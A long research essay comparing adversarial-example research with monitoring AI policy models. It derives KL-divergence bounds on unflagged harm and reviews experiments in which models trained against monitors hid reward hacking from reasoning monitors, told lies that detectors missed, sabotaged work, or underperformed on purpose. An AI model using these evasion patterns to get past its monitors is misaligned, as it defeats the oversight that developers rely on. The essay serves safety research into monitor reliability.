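Certificates for image classifiers best fit attacks that make changes people can't notice, the only category for which Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case. Pirates streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers tolerate obvious changes. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

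Most misconduct by a policy model belongs in the row with spam and malware. To certify a monitor against it, developers would have to describe every transcript that has the same harmful effect and prove that the monitor flags them all. Nobody knows how to write such a description for open-ended tasks. The theorem about detection and classification has the same problem, because it also requires a defined distance between inputs.

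What an attacker must give up to evade a monitor may be a more natural limit than distance. Gilmer and colleagues note that an imperfect malware detector can still be useful if it relies on features that are hard for attackers to change. A monitor might likewise check something the policy model cannot change without giving up most of the benefit of its misconduct. Developers could measure how much task reward the policy model loses when it avoids the flag, though this would not be a certificate.

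### Limiting the policy model instead

Some certificates assume a limit on how much the whole distribution of inputs changes, instead of a limit on each input. Kumar (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, guarantees a minimum accuracy when the distribution moves by a limited Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance that inputs must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Some inputs can therefore change a lot if others change little. This guarantee still requires a way to measure the distance between individual inputs. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) doesn't require one, because it uses the Hellinger distance, which compares only the probabilities that two distributions assign.

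The same idea gives a simple bound for policy models. The derivation below uses standard inequalities and is an illustration, not an established safety method. Let P be the distribution of transcripts the policy model produces before some further training, and Q the distribution afterward, on the same tasks. Let U be the set of harmful transcripts that a fixed text monitor does not flag.

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of transcripts. U is one such set, so

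Q(U) ≤ P(U) + TV(P, Q)

Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence between the two distributions in nats. Therefore

Q(U) ≤ P(U) + √(KL/2)

If unflagged harm occurs in 0.1% of transcripts before training, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats limits the rate after training to at most 10.1%, because the square root of half the divergence is 0.1, or 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the square root is 1, so the bound allows any rate.

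A sharper bound follows from sorting all transcripts into two groups, those in U and the rest. Merging outcomes in this way can never increase the KL divergence. With p for the rate of unflagged harm before training and q for the rate afterward,

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL

when KL measures the divergence of the trained model from the earlier one. With p at 0.1%, the highest possible rates after training are:

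| KL divergence (nats) | Square-root bound | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 1.1% | 0.17% |
| 0.02 | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 13% |
| 2 | No limit | 39% |
| 6.9 | No limit | No limit |

The last row follows because a model that produced only the transcripts in U, in the same proportions to one another as before, would have a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

These bounds hold no matter how training finds the monitor's errors, even if the trained model evades the monitor deliberately. They don't require defining a distance between transcripts or assuming anything about how the monitor works. But KL divergence adds up over a transcript. If the trained model's divergence from the earlier model averages only 0.001 nats per token, it reaches 10 nats over 10,000 tokens, and neither bound gives any protection.

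Developers would also have to establish the initial rate of unflagged harm. To show with 95% confidence that it is no higher than 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 transcripts with no unflagged harm, and some way other than the monitor to check them. The mix of tasks must also stay the same, because a small average divergence can hide a large change on a rare kind of task that later becomes common. A KL penalty in the reward is not enough by itself, because it discourages divergence without capping it.

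The bound covers a probe on a frozen copy of the model, which gives the same text the same score before and after training. It does not cover a probe that reads the trained model's own activations, because training can change those activations, and therefore the probe's score, without changing the text.

The guarantee also restricts what training can achieve, because the same inequality applies to every set of transcripts, including the set of successful ones. If a policy model completes 20% of its tasks before training, a divergence limit of 0.02 nats means it can complete at most about 28% afterward. Developers who want a much larger improvement have to allow a larger divergence, which also raises the possible rate of unflagged harm.

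## What happened when monitor scores entered training

The KL bounds in the previous section guarantee little once training changes a model substantially. Experiments are therefore the main evidence on whether developers can safely put a monitor's score in the reward, and their results differ widely. Some policy models stopped most of their misconduct, while others continued it and improved only their monitor scores. The monitor's accuracy, the KL penalty and the training method explain part of the difference, but runs with identical settings have also ended very differently.

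### The rise and fall of true quality

The most carefully measured precedent involves reward models, which are trained to stand in for human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a language model can optimize a reward model's score before real quality suffers. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model for the proxy's score and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

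The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The whole gain is gone at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

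Random errors in the proxy would not normally produce such a fall. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, true quality still rises on average by half as much as the score. A decline suggests that optimization found responses the proxy systematically misjudges.

Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem. A larger policy model did not make it noticeably worse, since the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the model moved but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that the result for the KL penalty may depend on their settings.

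The pattern has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) analyzes theoretically how the turning point depends on the number of human comparisons used to build the proxy.

These experiments measured general quality rather than misconduct, and a model produced the "true" quality scores. Unlike a quality score, a monitor penalty also has a floor. Once every response scores near zero, the penalty stops affecting training and only the task reward still matters. The experiments below show that misconduct may or may not have stopped by then.

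### Training pressure on written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of putting direct training pressure on a model's written reasoning. The estimate comes from a small existing training run that was not part of any production model, so its figures do not describe Argon.

During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

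If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start (89 open and 11 silent) became roughly 126 by the end (about 80 open and 46 silent). Someone who relied on the reasoning would see hacking fall by about a tenth, although it had risen by about a quarter and silent hacking had roughly quadrupled.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden, so it came under no direct pressure. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is fairly good evidence that the pressure caused the decline in the original one.

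### One score, very different conduct

Experiments by Zhou and Tao show that the outcome can also vary by chance. They trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to write short programs, with a reward that depended on one visible test. A response counted as cheating if it passed that test but failed a hidden one, and as genuine if it passed all the tests.

Two of the three monitors produced related scores from the written reasoning, and the third was an activation probe. Each monitor was used in three runs that differed only in random seed.

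| Monitor in the reward | Cheating at the end, by run | Genuine solutions, by run |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 98% | 0% |
| Reasoning score A | 16%, 94%, 88% | 42%, 1%, 3% |
| Reasoning score B | 93%, 13%, 9% | 1%, 30%, 34% |
| Activation probe | 95%, 97%, 96% | 1%, 1%, 1% |

The median score was zero in all six runs with a reasoning score, and the averages were no more informative. With score B, the run that cheated 93% of the time averaged 0.02, while the two better runs averaged 0.13 and 0.15, so developers who picked the run with the lowest average would have picked the worst model.

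The probe failed because Zhou and Tao had checked it at the end of the model's code, but during training it read the activations at a later position, after a fixed question and answer that the training software added. At that position, its score was about one in a billion from the first recorded step, whatever the model did. These three runs were therefore close to training with no monitor, and they can't show whether a working probe would have helped. They show that a monitor can pass a test on recorded responses and still be useless at the position where training reads it. Developers could catch this problem by running known misconduct through the complete training setup and checking the scores.

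The study used only one model, one coding task with an easy shortcut, three seeds per monitor and a single run without a monitor. The monitors were also weak. Given one cheating and one honest response, they ranked the cheating one as more suspicious only 73% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Zhou and Tao acknowledge that their reward made a score near zero easy to reach. The paper claims only that both outcomes can occur with the same settings and the same final score, and three runs per monitor are enough to show that. They are too few to establish how often each outcome occurs or whether score B is better than score A.

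Even in the better runs, the model cheated in 9% to 16% of responses, and it might have cheated more with further training.

### Detectors that produced honesty

In other experiments, training on monitor scores worked as intended. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

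The detector was a probe trained on 5% of the data, where the researchers knew which answers were lies. Its output determined how simulated human raters valued the remaining answers: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. These values represent raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless something alerts them to it. The researchers trained a reward model on the raters' choices, then used GRPO to train the policy model on the reward model's scores. They trained some policy models with direct preference optimization (DPO) instead, which uses fixed pairs of answers and doesn't have the model generate new ones during training.

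| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught in the dataset | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the change was abrupt. When the detection rate was below roughly 70% to 75%, the models lied most of the time, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of their lies.

This threshold is higher than a simple average predicts because the detection rate changed during training. If a detector catches a share t of lies at random, a lie earns 2 − 3t on average, which is less than the 1 earned by telling the truth once t exceeds one third. At 57%, the average lie would earn only 0.29. Training that started at this rate still led to lying because it favored the lies that went undetected, each of which earned twice as much as the truth.

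In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues that reward optimization can favor treating safety rules as obstacles when breaking them earns more, after penalties, than following them. Baum adds that further training can make an agent better at evading the monitor. A penalty that makes misconduct unprofitable at the start of training may therefore fail to do so later.

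The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty produced models that told undetected lies about 90% of the time, and a strong enough penalty brought lying close to zero. With a detector that caught about 90%, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. The two detectors were the same probe with different thresholds. The better one raised false alarms on 1% of honest answers instead of 0.1%, which seems an acceptable increase.

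Gao and colleagues saw little benefit from a KL penalty, but their result is consistent with Cundy and Gleave's. In both cases the penalty kept the model near its starting point. Cundy and Gleave started from a model that its developer had already trained to be honest, so the penalty kept it honest. A KL penalty would presumably keep a dishonest model dishonest just as well.

Some of the honesty may also be due to errors in the reward model. With the more accurate detector, undetected lies were so rare in the data that the reward model apparently did not learn to reward them. When Cundy and Gleave used a more powerful reward model, the policy models generally lied more at the same detection rate. The good results may therefore depend partly on the reward model's errors, which would not arise if a monitor's score went straight into the reward. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to need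 fewer examples to learn which lies a detector misses, though they also note that probes tend to be more accurate on larger models. They found no clear trend across models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, training models against deception probes with many combinations of settings. According to Zhou and Tao, the models often cheated and evaded the probe when the KL penalty was weak, and behaved honestly when both the KL penalty and the monitor penalty were strong enough. Zhou and Tao adapted their coding task from this study and used one of its weak KL settings. Their discouraging results therefore come from a setting where earlier work gave reason to expect trouble, and stronger penalties might have changed them.

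### Reversing concealment

Concealment learned in training is not necessarily permanent. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) first trained a small language model to pass the visible tests on the same kind of coding problem while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They then tried to repair the model without monitor scores, task rewards or labels of good and bad behavior.

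Their method rewards reasoning that is informative about the answer that follows. For each problem, the model writes n pairs of reasoning zᵢ and answer oᵢ. Each pair earns

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where x is the problem, π the model's probability for an answer and |oᵢ| the answer's length in tokens. The first term measures how well the answer's own reasoning predicts it, and the second how well the reasoning from all n attempts predicts it on average. If generic reasoning could precede any of the answers equally well, the two terms cancel and the reward is zero. If an answer has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning but 0.2 on average, the difference is log 4, or about 1.39, before dividing by length. The method concentrates on the least informative reasoning, and a further penalty discourages the model from changing which answers follow from a given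 piece of reasoning. Without that penalty, it could raise its reward by giving old phrases new, private meanings.

| | Concealing model | After repair | After a reward for longer reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine solutions | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Cheating | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| False alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

After the repair, cheating that went unnoticed fell from about 85% of all responses to about 17%, because honest work became more common and much of the remaining cheating became easier to see. Longer reasoning explains little of the improvement in detection (last column). Most of the gain in genuine solutions came from reasoning that the concealing model could already turn into correct code but rarely wrote.

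The method also worked on a larger model that had learned to deny product defects to customers. The model learned this concealment from documents describing a monitor and the threat of shutdown, and was never rewarded for it. Explicit denials fell from 56% to 25% of the cases with a defect, and the monitor caught 93% of the remaining denials, up from 40%.

This is only partial evidence for training with monitors, because the repair did not use monitor feedback. Anwar and colleagues left it out partly to avoid training the model to evade a particular monitor. They also cite earlier work in which directly rewarding a monitor's accuracy gave limited and inconsistent gains. After the repair, the coding model still cheated in about a quarter of its responses, and the monitor still missed most of that cheating. It is also unknown how much of the improvement would remain after further training for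 task reward.

### When conduct changes and when only the score does

Training can stop misconduct or only lower the monitor's score. The result seems to depend on how easily training can reach each outcome and how much task reward the model loses in each case.

Training on a monitor's score is most likely to change the score but not the model's behavior when the monitor reads something the model can change separately from its behavior. Written reasoning is the clearest example. In Google's run, a solution could take a shortcut whether or not the reasoning mentioned it, so the model could stop mentioning shortcuts and still take them. A low detection rate, a weak KL penalty and a training method that explores many responses all make this outcome more likely.

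Monitor pressure is more likely to change a model's conduct when the monitor flags nearly every form of misconduct the model might try and the model starts out mostly honest. It presumably also helps if honest work earns the task reward. In Zhou and Tao's experiments it often did not. The better runs passed the visible test in only 44% to 58% of responses, compared with 91% to 95% in the runs that mostly cheated. The monitor's score was at its floor in both, so the task reward favored cheating. A model that was better at programming would give up less reward by being honest, so monitor pressure may work better on tasks that the policy model can already do.

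Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, preferring training methods with little exploration, keeping the model close to an honest reference model, and checking it with other monitors not used in training. Parts of this advice conflict with how developers train their strongest models. Reinforcement learning depends on exploration, and Cundy and Gleave note that developers now train reasoning models with increasingly weak penalties for moving away from the reference model (KL penalties).

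Developers can't confirm any of these conditions from the monitor's own score, so they need an independent check on behavior. All the experiments here relied on one. Zhou and Tao ran hidden tests, as did Anwar and colleagues. Google examined the solutions themselves, and Cundy and Gleave had another language model compare each answer with the facts in the question. A small check can expose a serious failure. Zhou and Tao used 128 responses per run, and finding 12 cheating responses among them puts the true rate between about 5% and 16%, which is easy to distinguish from 94%. Detecting much rarer misconduct would need a far larger sample.

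Developers have to repeat the check for each run, since a recipe that worked with one random seed failed with another. They also have to check the model they will use, not an earlier checkpoint. In one of Zhou and Tao's runs, the model mixed honest and cheating responses for most of training and then switched to almost pure cheating at step 96 of 120, so a check at step 80 would have missed the change.

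## Where the comparison breaks down

The researchers in those experiments could change the reward, retrain the model and check its conduct with hidden tests. Defenders of image classifiers have no such control over attackers. Other differences favor the policy model, which may be more capable than its monitor and may do things that people can't reliably judge. Results from image research can therefore understate how well monitors work in some respects and overstate it in others.

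### Control over the attacker

An image classifier's defender usually sees only the pictures that arrive, whereas the developer of a policy model chooses its training data and rewards, holds its weights, and can record everything it writes and computes. Developers can keep a monitor out of training, inspect a suspicious model, or return to an earlier checkpoint. They can also train a model to make its written reasoning easier to monitor, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a method meant to do this. This control is probably the defender's largest advantage, because it lets developers remove much of the pressure that makes attacks on image classifiers effective.

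OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model released in September 2026, gives an example of how developers use this control. Monitors cover all of Astra's tool use inside the company, including in training runs, and page people who can stop a workload. OpenAI also paused any workload that did not meet its new safeguards.

Developers can make mistakes with this control. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought (a model's written reasoning) to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected three of Anthropic's models. Developers can therefore believe a signal is free of training pressure when it is not, though the incident doesn't prove that the models learned to hide anything.

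Even correct use of this control may not produce the intended model. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's written reasoning, yet Astra became better at controlling that reasoning during reinforcement learning. When its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about the reasoning's form or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

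Developers may also choose not to use their control fully. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) points out that a company may hesitate to pay to keep its models easy to monitor without assurance that competitors will do the same. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models and released it anyway, citing better results in its alignment tests.

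### What a flag costs

Someone who fails to fool an image classifier can usually try again. A policy model in training can too, because a flagged response only receives a lower reward. But after deployment, a single flagged act may lead developers to investigate the model and withdraw it.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that most research on query attacks ignores this kind of cost. They propose measuring an attack by

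cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the classifier flags, and c₀ and c_flagged are the costs of any query and the extra cost of a flagged one. On a social network, a flagged upload might cost the attacker an account. In their tests, half or more of the queries in every existing attack were flagged. The most economical attack needed a median of only 328 queries, but 244 of them raised a flag. New versions that traded flagged queries for harmless ones cut the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, in some cases by making hundreds of times more unflagged queries. That still leaves many flags. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) remarks that even a few hundred are plenty to alert a defender.

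A defender can also look for suspicious patterns across queries. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) kept a history of the pictures each user submitted. For every new picture, their detector found the 50 most similar ones in the history and raised an alarm if their average distance from the new picture was too small. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger an alarm. This works because an attack that searches by trial and error submits many slight variations of one picture.

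Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one triggered an average of 6,377 alarms and the other 288. Both triggered about one alarm per 51 queries. That is nearly the highest rate the design allows, because the detector needs 50 earlier pictures and clears its history after each alarm. Chen and colleagues then disguised the queries to look less alike, but each of these attacks still triggered at least a hundred alarms on average.

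*Blacklight* (2020) objects that a detector of this kind catches only a small proportion of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with many accounts can still complete the attack. A policy model has no equivalent of new accounts, because all its copies share the same weights. An alarm about one copy is therefore evidence about the others, and developers can withdraw them all at once.

False alarms limit this advantage. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of honest acts, and these errors are independent, an honest model has a 63% chance of at least one flag within 1,000 acts. Developers therefore can't shut down a model at every flag. They have to investigate, and they may not find the truth. Detectors based on query history have a similar problem. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives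 upper limits on how much they can catch at a given rate of false alarms. A coding agent has many legitimate reasons to repeat nearly the same action, so a monitor that treats repetition as suspicious would probably face this trade-off too.

### Repeated acts and correlated misses

Repeated harmful acts give a weak monitor more chances to catch a policy model, but those chances help less when the monitor's misses depend on the model's strategy. If the monitor catches each harmful act with probability 20%, independently of the others, its chance of catching the model within ten acts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Suppose instead that the monitor catches 40% of acts in half of all strategies and none in the other half, and the model keeps to one strategy. The average is still 20% per act, but the chance of catching the model within ten acts is only half of 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 50%.

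| Policy model's strategy | 1 act | 10 acts | 100 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor catches 20% of acts, independently | 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| Monitor catches 40% in half of all strategies, none in the rest | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Model always uses a strategy the monitor misses | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the middle row, additional acts barely improve the chance of detection. If a misbehaving model completes ten acts without being flagged, the probability that it is using an invisible strategy rises from 50% to 99.4%, so the same monitor is very unlikely to flag later acts.

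This is a general pattern. If q is the detection rate for a randomly chosen strategy, the chance of a catch within n acts is

1 − E[(1 − q)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[q])ⁿ

Jensen's inequality applies because (1 − q)ⁿ curves upward as q varies. For a given average detection rate, variation between strategies can only lower the chance of catching a model that sticks to one of them. A developer who measures only the average will therefore tend to overestimate how much repetition helps.

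Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the query-history detector can't detect an attack prepared offline against a surrogate, because such an attack leaves no failed queries to detect. Evasion that a policy model learns in training is similar, since the failed attempts happen before deployment. But developers own the training records and can search them for the flags that came before the evasion.

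OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest that detection rates can vary widely between kinds of misconduct. When OpenAI told the model to break into a decoy system, a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions caught every successful case. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost no cases when the model was told to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice test. These results show that averaging over kinds of misconduct could hide a nearly complete failure on one of them, but they don't measure a correlation, because the monitors and tasks differed.

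### When the task depends on what the monitor reads

An image attacker loses almost nothing by changing pixels, but a policy model may need the signal that its monitor reads. If the model can't plan a complicated act without writing out the steps, it must either expose the plan or do the act badly. A monitor can also read the model's activations, which have to carry whatever information the model uses.

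The best evidence comes from a test in which OpenAI asked models to solve math problems secretly while they did software work. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, so that it would need written reasoning. Astra solved them, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions detected the hidden work every time. The monitor had been told to look for irrelevant math, which made detection easier than usual. GPT-5.6 Sol almost completely failed at some problems that it could usually solve when they were its only task. These results support the idea that concealment can reduce capability.

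The protection covers only tasks that need written reasoning, and their number is shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute measured, in minutes, the difficulty of competition math problems that a model can solve half the time without writing any reasoning. The figure was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That is reassuring only as long as serious misconduct needs more reasoning than that, and deliberate underperformance already seems to need little.

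Astra's reasoning was also often shorter than its predecessor's, and sometimes almost empty, in tests that did not encourage it to evade anything. Monitors that read the reasoning did worse in these tests. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, most of the difference in monitor performance disappeared in several tests, but not in all of them. Astra's actions alone revealed more than its predecessor's did, partly because of quirks in the tests.

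Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, the text may be a poor guide to what the model is doing. Davies and Bearman distinguish needing to write text from writing text that describes the actual computation. A model might use the extra tokens for internal calculation while the text describes a different, plausible process. They therefore recommend testing separately whether the reasoning is necessary, readable and faithful. They also want outside experts to have access to the raw reasoning and to details of the model's design, because some designs let a model reason at length without writing it down.

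Monitoring doesn't necessarily fail if reasoning moves into activations. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares models that reason in words with models whose intermediate steps are lists of numbers. On math and question answering, whether the second kind was harder to monitor depended on the task and the monitor. If reasoning does move into activations, probes could replace some text monitoring. But training can change how a model encodes information without removing it, so the model's dependence on its activations protects a probe less than it may seem to.

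### Whether anyone can label the act

Image research has an unusually clear standard of success. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini points out that any five-year-old can tell a cat from guacamole. Some altered pictures are ambiguous, but people can usually agree on what the original shows. Experts may disagree about how to judge a policy model's behavior, even with plenty of time.

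Part of the difficulty is that the work can be too long and complex for a person to practically review. OpenAI gives the example of more than 10,000 lines of complex code by a superior programmer. Intent is also hard to judge, because a model's actions in a safety evaluation it does badly on may look the same whether it failed honestly or on purpose.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack the examples they would need to test a detector of strategic deception, which means systematically trying to create a false belief in order to achieve something. The paper compares the problem to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Watching what it does when the owner is skeptical would help distinguish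 the two explanations. Researchers can likewise vary a model's situation, but each behavior needs its own careful investigation.

Smith and colleagues' examples from AI are no easier to classify. In one experiment, a model that judged loan applications learned to exploit a bias in its reward without triggering the monitor meant to prevent this. They suspect this was a learned reflex rather than a plan. In other experiments, researchers told a model to play a deceptive character, which it may have treated as fiction. A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere. Counting false statements instead of judging intent to deceive avoids some of these problems, but researchers still have to establish what the model believed.

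Wrong labels can make a monitor's test results almost meaningless when misconduct is rare. Suppose 2% of transcripts contain misconduct, and reviewers identify all of it but also mislabel 5% of the honest transcripts. Of every 1,000 transcripts, they will label 69 as misconduct, 49 of them wrongly. A perfect monitor would flag only the 20 real cases and so appear to catch just 29% of misconduct.

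How much this difference favors the policy model depends on what the monitor is for. It is easy to check whether an agent sent a readable return label, and the agent's motive makes no difference to the customer. Smith and colleagues accept that developers can often measure and correct such harmful behavior without deciding whether it was strategic. Ground-truth labels are least reliable for long, expert-level work and for monitors meant to detect intent.

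### When the policy model is more capable than its monitor

In most image research, the attack is a calculation, so researchers don't have to ask whether the attacker is smarter than the classifier. But a policy model may understand its task better than its monitor does. In its standard tests of how well monitors can read Astra, OpenAI used a less capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitor. Theoretical work also indicates that a filter much weaker than the model it checks cannot be guaranteed to work for every model.

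However, relative ability is only one factor, as the Go adversaries showed, and what the monitor can read also matters. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra was much better than its predecessor at evading monitors that saw only its reasoning, but almost no sabotage got past a specialized monitor that saw the complete record. OpenAI built that monitor to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms, so its results show what could be detected from the record rather than what a practical system would catch. The production system, which pages the security team only for urgent cases, sometimes gave successful sabotage a lower priority.

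A capable policy model probably gains the most advantage over a monitor that can read everything but can't recognize the significance of what it reads. Giving the monitor more access doesn't solve that problem, but independent tests of the finished work sometimes can.

### Whether to assume an optimizing opponent

Adversarial-example research asks how a classifier does against the worst input that an attacker can find. Carlini defends this approach even for people who don't expect an attacker. If somebody who is trying to make a system fail can't do it, chance won't do it either. In symbols, let d(s) be the probability that a monitor catches strategy s. If a policy model uses each strategy with probability P(s), then

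Σ P(s) d(s) ≥ minₛ d(s)

The average detection rate can never be lower than the worst-case rate, so a developer who could establish the worst-case rate would not need to know whether the model wants to evade the monitor, how it learned to, or how its habits might change. This is a strong argument for worst-case evaluation when the developer knows little about the model.

In practice, nobody can establish a monitor's worst-case detection rate for open-ended behavior, because a test finds only the worst strategy the tester tried. That rate can also greatly understate how useful a monitor is. A monitor that catches all but one strategy in a million has a worst-case detection rate of zero, even if no policy model would ever use that strategy.

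A deeper objection is that models may not fail like optimizers at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, such as choosing the same wrong answer on every attempt. Variance is the part that changes between attempts. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as incoherent or more so on the hardest ones. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents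 than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

If they are right, repeated acts favor the monitor. A model that misbehaves in a new, random way each time belongs in the top row of the table of repeated acts, where a monitor that catches 20% of acts has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten. The model moves to the middle row only if it keeps to one strategy, and to the bottom row only if something has selected a strategy that the monitor misses.

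The evidence for this view is limited. Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on tasks that did not involve evading a monitor. They also measured how errors divide between consistent and random ones, and even a small consistent share could cause most of the harm if a monitor catches the random errors. Most importantly, training can select for evasion even if the model pursues no goal. This kind of selection occurs in reward hacking, which Hägele and colleagues conclude deserves relatively more attention.

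Tests of Astra leave the question open. Most of the evasion OpenAI reports happened because testers asked for it, so it shows ability rather than inclination. But in the decoy test, merely telling Astra about a monitor that read its reasoning made that monitor catch less. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as its predecessor. That probably reflects better behavior, but if the flags relied on Astra's reasoning, some of the drop could be because that reasoning revealed less.

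A monitor hardened against the worst case may catch less ordinary misconduct. In the earlier example of strong and weak clues, the ordinary classifier was right 99.4% of the time normally and 0.6% under attack, while the robust one was right 90% of the time in both cases. If these were detection rates, the robust monitor would catch more overall once evasive acts made up about 10% of misconduct. Developers should expect the evasive share to be above that level if they have trained a policy model against the monitor, but it may be well below if they have kept the monitor out of training and selection.

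Measuring the actual share is difficult. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41% and 51% of samples at the two highest reasoning settings. Apollo therefore does not consider the low rates of misbehavior in its tests substantial evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere.
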